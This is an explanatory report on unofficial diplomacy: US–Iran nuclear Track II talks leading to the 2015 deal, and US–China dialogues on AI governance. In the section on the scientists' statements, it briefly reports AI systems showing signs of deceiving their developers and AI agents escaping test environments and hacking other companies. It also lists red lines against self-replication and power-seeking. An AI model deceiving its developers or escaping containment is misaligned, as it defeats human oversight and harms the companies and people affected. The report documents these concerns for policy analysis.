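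The group met 14 times between December 2002 and February 2008, mostly in Stockholm and usually for two days. The Americans were mainly former diplomats, including Thomas Pickering, who had been ambassador to Russia, Israel and the United Nations. Most of the Iranians were academics with good connections to the reformist president, Mohammad Khatami. Zarif was a serving official, and the American organisers briefed Iran's UN ambassador regularly between meetings. DiMaggio met him many times over the decade, according to Asia Society's *Meet the Behind-the-Scenes Players in Current US-Iranian Nuclear Negotiations*.

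At first the Iranians were reluctant to put anything in writing. In January 2004 one of them proposed a joint document, and by August 2005 the group had agreed on one. It set out the two countries' differences and suggested a framework for diplomacy modelled on the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué between the United States and China. The Americans discussed it with senior State Department officials on 1 September. But Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had just become president of Iran, and the Iranian participants were losing their access to the government. The organisers tried to recruit conservatives but failed. In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told them that Tehran was suspending all Track II talks.

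The meetings probably cost little. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Gestating an Iran Deal*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the Fund's support for what became known as the Iran Project at $4.3 million, but that includes years of work in Washington after the meetings had stopped. In 2008 the Fund's Iran grants together made up about 11 per cent of its peace and security budget.

Slim found good evidence that ideas from the talks reached officials. The Americans briefed the White House, the State Department and Congress, and sometimes took officials' questions to the Iranians and brought back answers. The Iranians said their reports went to the office of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who has the last word on nuclear policy. One American recalled that the Bush administration had thought the Iranian regime was about to collapse, and said the group "convinced key official players" otherwise.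 No official paper confirms this, and Slim was working for the Fund and relied heavily on participants' accounts. DiMaggio, who had helped to run the dialogue and so had little reason to understate its influence, judged in *Track II Diplomacy* that the impact of such talks on official policy "was limited" because relations between the governments were so volatile.

### Pugwash in The Hague and Paris

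Pugwash reached the Iranian conservatives whom Luers could not recruit. It held four meetings in 2008, three in the Netherlands and one in Vienna. Its executive director, Jeffrey Boutwell, told VOA that Pugwash neither sought nor received approval from the American government. The participants included William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense who was advising Barack Obama's presidential campaign, and serving Iranian officials, whose presence made the meetings Track 1.5.

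Mark Fitzpatrick, a retired American diplomat, attended the session of 2–3 August 2008 in The Hague and described it to the US embassy in London. According to the embassy's leaked cable to Washington of 12 August, *Iranian Pugwash Participants Claim Tehran Indifferent to Sanctions but Wants Direct Flights* (2008), the Iranians included an adviser to Ahmadinejad and deputies of the chief nuclear negotiator, Saeed Jalili. The Iranians insisted that sanctions did not hurt them, which Fitzpatrick did not believe, and kept asking for direct flights to the United States.

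The Americans included Puneet Talwar, then an aide to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In 2011 and 2012, when he worked at the White House, he was one of two officials who held preparatory meetings with Iranians in Oman, according to Al-Monitor's *Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel* (2015). He is the clearest personal link between the private talks and the eventual deal. The talks in The Hague gave him a chance to hear the Iranian arguments from people close to Ahmadinejad, but he was already a specialist and would probably have gone to Oman anyway.

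Pugwash continued its meetings, and in December 2012 it brought 21 people from eight countries to Paris, including Iran's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Butcher (2013), in *The Iranian Nuclear Debate*, thanks the Norwegian foreign ministry and the Carnegie Corporation, among others, for supporting Pugwash's Middle East work, so the funding came from a government as well as foundations. The participants thought that any deal would have to recognise Iran's right to enrich, lift sanctions and proceed in phases. Some wondered whether bilateral talks would be more effective. One suggested getting around the problem of Iran's "right" by signalling acceptance of enrichment early on without formally conceding it.

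The deal followed much of this outline, but the group had not invented it. Participants also discussed a plan called "stop, shut, ship", under which Iran would stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, shut its underground plant at Fordow and ship its more enriched uranium abroad. The six powers had put those demands to Iran that May, and American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman. The participants in Paris also made an important mistake in concluding that waiting until after Iran's June 2013 election would not help.

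### A jointly run enrichment plant

The best-known idea from the people around the Stockholm dialogue was for a consortium of Iran and other governments, perhaps France and Germany, to jointly run the enrichment plant on Iranian soil. Luers, Pickering and Jim Walsh, a nuclear expert at MIT, proposed it in "A Solution for the US–Iran Nuclear Standoff", published in The New York Review of Books in March 2008. Bush was then insisting that Iran do no enrichment at all. Luers, Pickering and Walsh pointed out that Iran had gone from 164 centrifuges to about 3,000 in 18 months, and that sanctions had not slowed it down.

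Foreign managers would work in the plant every day and see its records, so Iran would struggle to make bomb material there unnoticed. Iran would also find it harder to build a secret plant elsewhere, because the foreigners would know its engineers and what they were working on. In exchange, Iran could enrich uranium legally and would gain trade and technical help. Luers described the plan as the best of several bad options.

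| | The 2008 proposal | The 2015 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment in Iran | Allowed, at low levels only | Allowed, up to 3.67 per cent for 15 years |
| Who runs the plant | Iran and foreign governments | Iran |
| Main safeguard | Foreign managers and staff on site | Limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks, with IAEA monitoring |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing; light-water reactors only | No reprocessing for 15 years; Iran rebuilds its Arak reactor to make less plutonium |
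| Inspections | Iran implements the IAEA's Additional Protocol | Iran applies the Additional Protocol provisionally |
| Enforcement | Security Council resolution with automatic penalties | Security Council resolution that lets sanctions return |

The negotiators therefore dropped the consortium, the most distinctive part of the proposal, and relied instead on numerical limits, such as a maximum of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium for ten years. American scientists chose the limits to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The Iranians at The Hague had said in August 2008 that they would firmly reject the conditions that Pickering's group attached to a consortium. The embassy suspected that domestic politics was the reason, because the brother of one of Ahmadinejad's rivals had reportedly written Iran's own consortium offer that spring.

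Much of what the proposal and the agreement have in common predates 2008. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice, was a standard IAEA document that Iran had already followed for a time. The idea of a consortium was also older. Replying to letters in The New York Review of Books in April 2008, Luers, Pickering and Walsh acknowledged that the Italian physicist Maurizio Martellini had discussed it with Iranian officials in 2005. Iran itself had called for foreign partners in September 2005. In June 2007, John Thomson and Geoffrey Forden of MIT had explained a similar plan at the United Nations Association, with Luers, Pickering and Walsh in the audience.

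The proposal's more important argument was that Washington should stop demanding zero enrichment. Pickering and Luers were respectable backers of that view, and Walsh took the proposal to a Senate committee in April 2008, according to MIT News. They may have made it easier for others in Washington to agree. But the other five powers also came to favour limited enrichment, and Iran kept installing centrifuges, which was a stronger argument for dropping the demand than any article.

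### The Oman channel

The American government changed its position on enrichment in a backchannel set up by Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who was on good terms with both countries and had helped to free three American hikers from an Iranian prison. Eizenstat writes in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal* that John Kerry, then a senator, met the sultan in December 2011 with the administration's consent. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Kerry suggested in one of his messages to Tehran that Iran would be able to enrich uranium under a deal. If so, he went further than his government, whose officials still maintained at a low-level meeting in July 2012 that Iran could import enriched uranium but not make it.

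In March 2013 William Burns, the Deputy Secretary of State, flew secretly to Muscat and told the Iranians that the United States could accept limited enrichment. Ali Asghar Khaji, the head of the Iranian delegation, answered harshly and objected to American talk of carrots and sticks ("Iranians are not donkeys!"). He also wanted the United States to recognize a right to enrich. Burns refused, but the two governments were finally discussing terms.

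Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, had needed Khamenei's permission for these contacts. He told Iran Times (2016) that Khamenei gave it, with four conditions, after the sultan wrote that the Americans were ready to negotiate. In another interview, which RFE/RL reported, Salehi said that Khamenei's office then told him to stop until after the presidential election.

Hassan Rouhani won that election in June 2013 after promising to settle the nuclear dispute. According to Al-Monitor, Salehi told him about the secret talks only afterwards, and Rouhani was shocked. He made Zarif his foreign minister. Burns's team and two new Iranian negotiators, Abbas Araghchi and Majid Ravanchi, had a draft interim agreement by October. The six powers and Iran signed a revised version in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Under it, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and received $4.2 billion of its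 frozen oil money.

These dates weaken the case for the Iran Project. Its Iranian members had lost their influence by 2006, and several later faced censure or prosecution. Zarif, its most valuable contact, was out of high office from 2007 until August 2013. By the time he returned, the secret channel was a year old and Washington had already made its main concession, so his earlier meetings with Americans could have helped only with the negotiations that followed. DiMaggio and others contacted him soon after his appointment, and it must have been useful that people in New York and Washington knew how he argued and what he wanted. But Rouhani would presumably have appointed Zarif, an experienced diplomat, even without those earlier meetings.

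### What the negotiators credited

In *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran*, a radio interview given a week after the final deal, Burns (2015) stressed direct, quiet contact between the governments. He also mentioned economic pressure, which had halved both Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency, and said that progress began after Rouhani's election and Zarif's appointment. He did not mention private dialogues. Salehi's account centres on Oman and Khamenei. In remarks quoted by the Washington Institute, Araghchi likewise said that Khamenei had ordered the negotiations while Ahmadinejad was president, after Kerry sent messages through Oman.

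The negotiators' silence about Track II is only weak evidence that it didn't help. Burns was answering questions about his own secret trips. An Iranian official would have been unwise to thank an American foundation, because in 2010 Iran's intelligence ministry had named several organisations involved in Track II as "subversive". But the explanations the negotiators did give fit the sequence of events well.

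Sanctions and Iran's 2013 election each explain part of the deal. The election brought in people who wanted to finish the talks quickly, but it cannot have started them, because Iran's leaders agreed to secret talks while Ahmadinejad was still president. Sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, but the deal was possible only because Washington dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Eizenstat attributes that change to a lack of alternatives. Obama thought that bombing would set the programme back by three years at most and drive it underground, and by the end of 2012 Iran had enough enriched uranium for about six bombs if it were enriched further.

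The deal would very probably have happened without the Stockholm meetings. The meetings may have helped some American officials see sooner that the regime would last and that parts of it were willing to negotiate. DiMaggio noted that several American participants in Track II talks later held important posts under Obama, so they brought some of what they had learned into government. Other outsiders helped later. Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts, says negotiators consulted its analyst Ali Vaez at all hours during the last week in Vienna.

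### Dialogue and advocacy

Critics of the deal thought the Iran Project had much more influence. In a Times of Israel blog post, Brodsky called it a "pro-Iran lobbying group" and said Obama had adopted its blueprint. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund also paid for most of a $4 million campaign to build support for a deal, which the Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco peace group, began in 2010. In 2016 Obama's adviser Ben Rhodes said the White House had "created an echo chamber" of outside experts, and named Ploughshares among the groups that had helped spread its message.

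The critics are right that the Fund paid for advocacy. Slim wrote that after Ahmadinejad's election the project focused less on dialogue and more on influencing debate in the United States. Its members testified to Congress, briefed both presidential campaigns in 2008 and later published a letter supporting Obama's diplomacy. Heintz funded the dialogue, helped moderate it and took part in it. Slim warned that a funder in that position might find it hard to stop paying for a dialogue that was no longer working.

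The participants could answer some of these criticisms. Luers, Pickering and Walsh published their plan on their own initiative, separately from the dialogue. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Iran Project* page openly states that the project supports negotiations and that its purpose is to improve American security. The Ploughshares campaign began two years after the last Stockholm meeting. As for the charge of being "pro-Iran", the three men had proposed conditions so strict that Ahmadinejad's adviser rejected them.

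Opponents of a deal had rich donors as well. According to *Philanthropy and the Iran Nukes Deal*, Bernard Marcus, a co-founder of Home Depot, gave nearly $11 million in one year to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which wanted a tougher policy. That is more than twice what the Iran Project reportedly received from the Fund in over a decade. The comparison answers the complaint that money had tilted the debate towards a deal. But an official who hears from a dialogue's organisers that the Iranians are ready to talk still has to weigh that claim knowing that the same people are campaigning for talks.

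The project's critics and funders benefit about equally from claims that it supplied Obama's blueprint. Heintz was fairly modest, comparing the grants to acupuncture needles and saying that philanthropy had "contributed in a meaningful way" to progress.

### After the agreement

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, less than three years after it was reached. Obama had not made it a treaty because the Senate would not have approved one, so his successor could abandon it without congressional approval. The private talks had done little to change the minds of Republicans in Congress. Trump restored sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits on enrichment.

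The unofficial contacts outlasted the agreement. Pugwash sent a delegation to Tehran in June 2019 (Russian Pugwash Committee, 2019). Participants at a Track 1.5 workshop in March 2025 saw a wide gap between the two sides, because Iran wanted to keep most of the nuclear progress it had made since 2018 and the main Western countries would not accept that (European Leadership Network, *Track 1.5 on Iran and Nuclear Diplomacy*, 2025). Araghchi, now foreign minister, led new negotiations with the Trump administration that April.

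In May another Pugwash delegation held a workshop in Tehran and argued for a "respectful and mutually agreeable nuclear deal", according to Pugwash's *Tehran meetings on the Iran nuclear issue*. One member wrote in Project Ploughshares' *Diplomacy with Iran Still Possible, but Window Narrowing Fast* that he had heard directly from Araghchi, Zarif and Iran's president. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed its enrichment plants nine days later. On 5 March 2026 Pugwash condemned a second attack on Iran, by the United States and Israel together.

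American and Iranian officials had been negotiating for two months when war began in 2025, so the war was not caused by the lack of a way to talk. Twenty years of meetings had left each country with people who understood the other's position well, but they could affect policy only while their own leaders wanted to hear from them. Iran's leaders had largely stopped wanting to in 2005, and American leaders stopped in 2017.

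## Who runs and pays for the US–China dialogues on AI, and what happens in them?

American and Chinese officials meet often, unlike American and Iranian ones, but they held no official talks on AI until May 2024. By then, private groups had been discussing the subject for more than four years. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who surveyed some of the participants in 2026.

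Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run the best-documented US–China dialogue on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, who sign a public statement after each meeting. A third series, which met in Thailand in May 2024, is mostly about weapons. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy.

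| Series | Conveners | Start | Funders | Participants | Subject | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Brookings; CISS | October 2019 | Berggruen Institute; Minderoo Foundation | Former officials and security scholars | AI in national security | Parallel glossaries, essays and reports |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum, with senior scientists | October 2023 | Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting | Computer scientists, governance scholars, some company heads | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Joint statements |
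| Thailand series | None identified | Took up AI in about 2018 | None identified | Retired American officers and officials, with Chinese counterparts | Autonomous weapons and how to test them | None identified |
| Digital economy | National Committee; China-U.S. Green Fund | Eighth round in October 2025 | None identified | Former officials, scholars, industry figures | Chips, AI, 5G and 6G | Consensus agreement |

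Concordia's count includes talks with Europeans. CISS held four of those in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation (Tsinghua CISS, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes meetings of American and Chinese AI experts, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026). The Grandview Institute in Beijing and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group, run a dialogue on nuclear stability that also covers AI. The Asia Society and Chinese government agencies discuss AI alongside trade in a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 and met for the third time in August 2026 (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026). Including the four in the table, this makes about eight dialogues, so Concordia's list probably includes several more.

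The organisers disclose little about their funding. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* credits the Berggruen Institute, which the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded in Los Angeles, and the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation, but gives no amounts. On the Chinese side, CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, supported the third Grandview–Inter Mediate meeting. CUSEF is hardly independent in the way American foundations are, because its founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first chief executive under Chinese rule.

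Forrest is a more visible patron than the Ford Foundation's officers were. In January 2025 he spoke at the opening of a public event on the dialogue (transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025). Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who leads the American team, first thanked him and stressed that Brookings was independent. Forrest then said the project began with his own conversation with "a very senior leader" and promoted a slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens".

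Forrest's slogan resembles some of the group's work. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* starts from the harm that military AI could do to civilians. But protecting civilians is a central purpose of the laws of war, so a group of security scholars could easily have started there without a donor's influence.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue grew out of a CISS session on AI at a conference in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who headed CISS, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, one of the American founders, said they were worried about an arms race between two countries that had no channel for explaining their intentions. The talks were kept bilateral because he thought nuclear norms had first emerged between the two superpowers and then spread.

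The group had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The meetings take place in third countries and usually last two days, though they moved online during the pandemic. More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025. More than 40 attended the Munich meeting in February 2026, about twice as many as attended the first Pugwash conference.

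The group published nothing for its first few years. Meserole thinks this reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations also helped, especially after the pandemic forced the participants, who already knew each other, onto video calls.

The two teams also exchanged memos before the early rounds. Meserole thought the most useful ones were those in which each side described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that Chinese officers don't know an image-recognition system can mistake a bus for a missile launcher, they will expect China to deploy such a system early, and may skip some of their own tests to avoid falling behind. If Chinese planners assume the same about the Americans, both sides may field unreliable weapons even though each understands the problem. A memo describing the fault shows the other side that its writers know about it, which removes that reason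 to rush. Meserole said the memos helped the group answer people who wanted to deploy quickly, but he didn't name a weapon that either country delayed.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios used in the dialogues. She began with short hypotheticals and included nuclear weapons from the first attempt, though she was unsure whether the group was ready to discuss them. She found that a fictional case let people discuss things that were otherwise too awkward. In her scenarios, nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later the group played full games in person, with Americans and Chinese on the same team, trying to stop an AI error from escalating a conventional war.

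The teams took turns writing the scenarios. Schneider said that each side's choice of scenario showed which dangers it worried about most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who played in the games, thought afterward that AI would give commanders better information faster but would also make escalation harder to predict.

**Definitions.** Early on, the participants found that they were using the same words for different things, so they decided that each team would write a glossary and they would compare the two. They took encouragement from a glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022. In Munich in February 2024 they discussed six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The American team published its first list that August, then added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026, according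 to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).

The definition of an autonomous weapon shows why this was worth doing. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Chinese government's definition, in a paper for a 2018 UN meeting, also required, among other things, that nobody be able to stop the weapon after it had started. A drone that picks its own targets but that an operator can recall is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. If both governments promised to ban autonomous weapons, China could keep building that drone without breaking its promise.

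The later entries cover larger dangers. The American glossary defines an "existential risk" as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. Most writers reserve the term for human extinction or something equally irreversible. "Loss of control" means that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. At the twelfth round, the two sides proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

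By early 2024, the participants had agreed that AI weapons should obey the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. They had also agreed that people, not machines, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that November.

It would still allow an AI system to analyse the warning data and recommend a launch, with a person approving the recommendation in two minutes. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, similarly wrote in his reply to Sisson's essay that in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval with little chance to intervene.

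### What the delegates recommended

In her essay, Sisson proposed ways for the governments to decide which dangers to tackle first. Nobody can estimate the probability of each kind of accident, so the governments can't rank the dangers by multiplying probability by damage. She suggested that they instead count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of weapon or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun preferred to combine methods, because an immature technology can suddenly come into use.

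Kahl's reply listed measures that a government could adopt fairly quickly:

- Notify the other side of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms.
- Require a person to authorise any use of weapons when the two countries' ships or aircraft meet in routine encounters.
- Agree on ways to verify voices and texts on official channels, so that a deepfake cannot pass for a message from the other government.
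- Promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications.

Sun wanted the two countries to agree on which military uses of AI should be strictly off limits. In his contribution to the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, he called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposed examining those systems step by step to find where AI is dangerous, and asking Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, put more emphasis on rebuilding trust. She also wanted each side to list the subjects on which it would not cooperate and then stop adding to the list.

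None of these measures is very surprising, and several resemble Cold War agreements. Sun's and Kahl's lists overlap enough that diplomats could start drafting from them. Xiao acknowledged in January 2025 that tension between the two countries had kept progress "to some degree limited", and that new sanctions made the meetings harder.

The participants also disagreed about where the technology was going. Ryan Hass of Brookings said the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Dong Ting of CISS attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition that treats knowledge as endless accumulation, and partly to Chinese companies' interest in practical applications. The group nevertheless worked on the meaning of "loss of control" at its next two rounds after Munich in 2025,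 according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more like early Pugwash, because their central figures are scientists who helped create the technology. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of modern neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have signed statements from the dialogues. The most prominent Chinese signatories are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Bengio and Hinton work in Canada, and other signatories come from Britain and elsewhere, so the series is not strictly a US–China dialogue.

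| Meeting | Red lines | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should define them and shut down any system that crosses one | Registration of powerful models; independent audits; a third of AI research spending to go to safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific lines | National registration; better tests for dangerous abilities; more joint research |
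| Venice, September 2024 | "Tripwires" that would warn of danger | Emergency plans between states; proof of safety before release; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate | Safety assurances from developers; research on systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement is the most concrete about what AI must not do. Under its five lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, or substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could cross one of the other lines. Some company leaders signed the statement, which IAPS, an American think tank, considered notable because Chinese executives had warned publicly of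 catastrophic risks less often than American ones.

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists turned to how to enforce these red lines. A company could sincerely accept all five and still dispute whether its model's power-seeking was "undue" or its help with a weapon "substantial". The Venice statement therefore asked for research that would let states check the claims of developers and other states. The Shanghai statement added that some existing systems had already shown signs of deceiving their developers.

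The American and Soviet governments had a similar argument over the test ban. They agreed on the goal but spent years arguing about the number of inspections. But an underground explosion is a discrete event, and seismologists already knew roughly what to measure. Researchers still lack a test that reliably shows whether a capable AI system is hiding something.

By September 2026, Kimmel was citing AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Whether such incidents cross the Beijing line depends on how much damage they do, but AI systems were gaining an ability that the scientists had wanted to prevent in 2024.

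The scientists' proposals also covered more ordinary kinds of regulation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists model registration, risk evaluation and thresholds for computing power among the main subjects of such dialogues. The scientists ask far more of governments than the Brookings–Tsinghua group does, and they publish much sooner. They also say less about armies, although armies will be among the most important users of AI.

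### Weapons tests and trade

The group that met in Thailand was more practical. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined it around 2020. He and an anonymous former senior official described the meetings in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The American team met Pentagon officials before the May 2024 session and planned to report back to them afterwards.

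According to the unnamed official, the Chinese participants at first wanted to agree on broad principles. The Americans responded with a role-play between two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In it, an autonomous weapon hits an aircraft and kills its pilot, and the country that fired it blames an error by the algorithm. The group quickly saw that nobody would believe that explanation unless the country had built a record of testing its weapons and being open about the results. The official thought the exercise was revealing for the Chinese, though no Chinese participant gave an account.

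The talks then moved to testing standards. Neither country would let the other investigate an accident on its territory, so the group tried to write rules for how each should investigate its own and assure the other that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until engineers had repaired it. The discussion was sometimes unpleasant. When a Chinese official suggested that a 75 per cent safety level would do, the Americans asked whether he accepted a 25 per cent chance of an accident. He replied, "One dead American?" and the former official wasn't sure whether he was joking.

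The digital economy dialogue, which the National Committee runs jointly with the China-U.S. Green Fund, deals mainly with commerce. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) sets out what the dialogue's members agreed in Beijing that October. They wanted the two governments to refrain from cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres and critical infrastructure, and to develop AI testing methods that would work in both countries. They also pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two officials could agree to discuss it and arrive with different agendas.

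The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and a silicon company executive. The agreement also recommended easier licences for chips with civilian uses, which would benefit the Chinese chip industry. An American official would want to know who took part before accepting all the recommendations, though the industry's involvement is no reason to reject the advice about AI.

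### Who holds the technology

In 1964, an American physicist who wanted to limit missile defences needed to convince two governments, because governments owned all the missiles, but the most capable AI systems belong to companies. Edelman, of the Brookings–Tsinghua group, said that AI is fundamentally "a private sector invention" and that no state has a monopoly on it. If participants in a dialogue agree that no model should improve itself without human approval, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba must act on it. Governments can pass laws to compel them, but that adds a step between the meeting and the result.

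Private ownership matters less for military AI, which governments buy and control, but military AI is hard to detect. Governments could check the 1972 limits by using satellites to count missile silos. Kahl points out that the same AI software may run on military and civilian networks, and that an observer can hardly tell a drone with AI from one without it. An inspector would have to examine the software, and few armed forces would let a rival do that.

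These differences make technical knowledge more important, but few participants have it. Xu and Sun argued in 2024 that this shortage narrowed the talks to geopolitics. They thought researchers could move the discussion from negotiating positions to specific problems, such as safety benchmarks, and could run joint projects on deepfakes or biased algorithms. Kennedy raised a similar objection in 1962, when he pointed out that no seismologist had signed the Pugwash proposal for black boxes.

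The complaint is less true of the International Dialogues, and the other series have started to include people from industry. Meserole now directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. In Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), Fu Hongyu, who runs an AI governance centre at the Alibaba Research Institute, discussed what industry could contribute. Karson Elmgren, who once worked at OpenAI, went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 with two other Americans to discuss loss of control (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). But these are policy specialists, and the engineers who train the newest models are mostly absent, whereas several of the early Pugwash scientists had worked on the bomb.

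The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry groups either admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. The National Committee's group went further and proposed that the leading laboratories hold a dialogue on loss of control. Participants in such meetings would be better informed but less free to speak. A retired general can say what he thinks about testing, but an engineer has to protect her employer's trade secrets, and her government, in either country, may regard what she knows as a matter of national security.

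Former negotiators also expect less from talks than the people in Track II do. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from Track II and AI safety to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The survey covered only thirteen people, mostly from one man's contacts, so it doesn't prove much. Still, the officials had watched real talks fail, and some people in Track II may be more optimistic because they haven't negotiated themselves.

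Even a well-informed group may not know whom to brief. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American agencies and departments with some role in governing advanced AI, and finds none clearly in charge of testing models or negotiating with China about them. It describes a similar problem in Beijing. The Pugwash scientists had far fewer people to reach in Moscow.

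### The Chinese institutes

The Chinese participants are well connected. Tsinghua is a state university, and a former vice minister set up the dialogue with Brookings. In January 2026 CISS held a forum on AI and security with participants from the armed forces' National Defense University and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, among others, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026). The China Institutes have long had ties to China's main intelligence service.

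This should help ideas reach officials. The unnamed American in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster. But it also makes it hard to know what Chinese participants really think. Xiao writes that Washington should stop treating China exclusively as a rival, which may be her own view but is also her government's. The Americans who met Soviet scientists had the same difficulty.

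The American participants are not entirely independent of their government either. Kahl was under secretary of defense until 2023, and Kelly and colleagues, who travelled as private researchers, wrote that they had "made the American case". Unlike the Chinese participants, however, they can publicly attack their own president's AI policy and still expect an invitation to the next meeting.

AI researchers in the two countries also have many more ways to learn from each other than physicists did in the 1960s. They read the same papers, attend some of the same conferences and can download each other's open models. A Chinese computer scientist can follow American arguments about alignment without a foundation flying her to Munich. But she can't easily learn from published papers how the American armed forces would react if a Chinese system made a mistake.

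## Have the AI dialogues changed what Washington and Beijing do?

The public evidence does not show that an unofficial dialogue changed either government's policy on AI. Since 2023 the two governments have taken several steps that dialogue participants had recommended, but officials had their own reasons for each step, and sometimes they had the idea first. The strongest case for the dialogues' influence is in China, where regular participants helped found the country's AI safety body.

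### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi started the official talks at a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, when they agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They made no joint promise to keep AI out of armed drones and the control of nuclear warheads, although some press reports had predicted one.

Unofficial meetings about the same risks had taken place shortly before. In July and October 2023, Chinese experts met people from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere in Geneva, with the knowledge of both governments. The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety also took place that October. These meetings may have influenced the presidents. But officials in both capitals were already working on the subject because Britain had invited them to an AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where both countries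 signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm from AI.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. (Chhabra had been a fellow at Brookings, but that doesn't show he took part in its talks with Tsinghua.) Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese. The Americans wanted to talk about safety and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, which include export controls on advanced chips.

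Washington had said in advance that it would not negotiate over those restrictions, so the Chinese could only protest them. Each government issued its own public summary of the meeting. They set no date for another, and Biden's government never held one. The two countries cooperated a little more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI that year.

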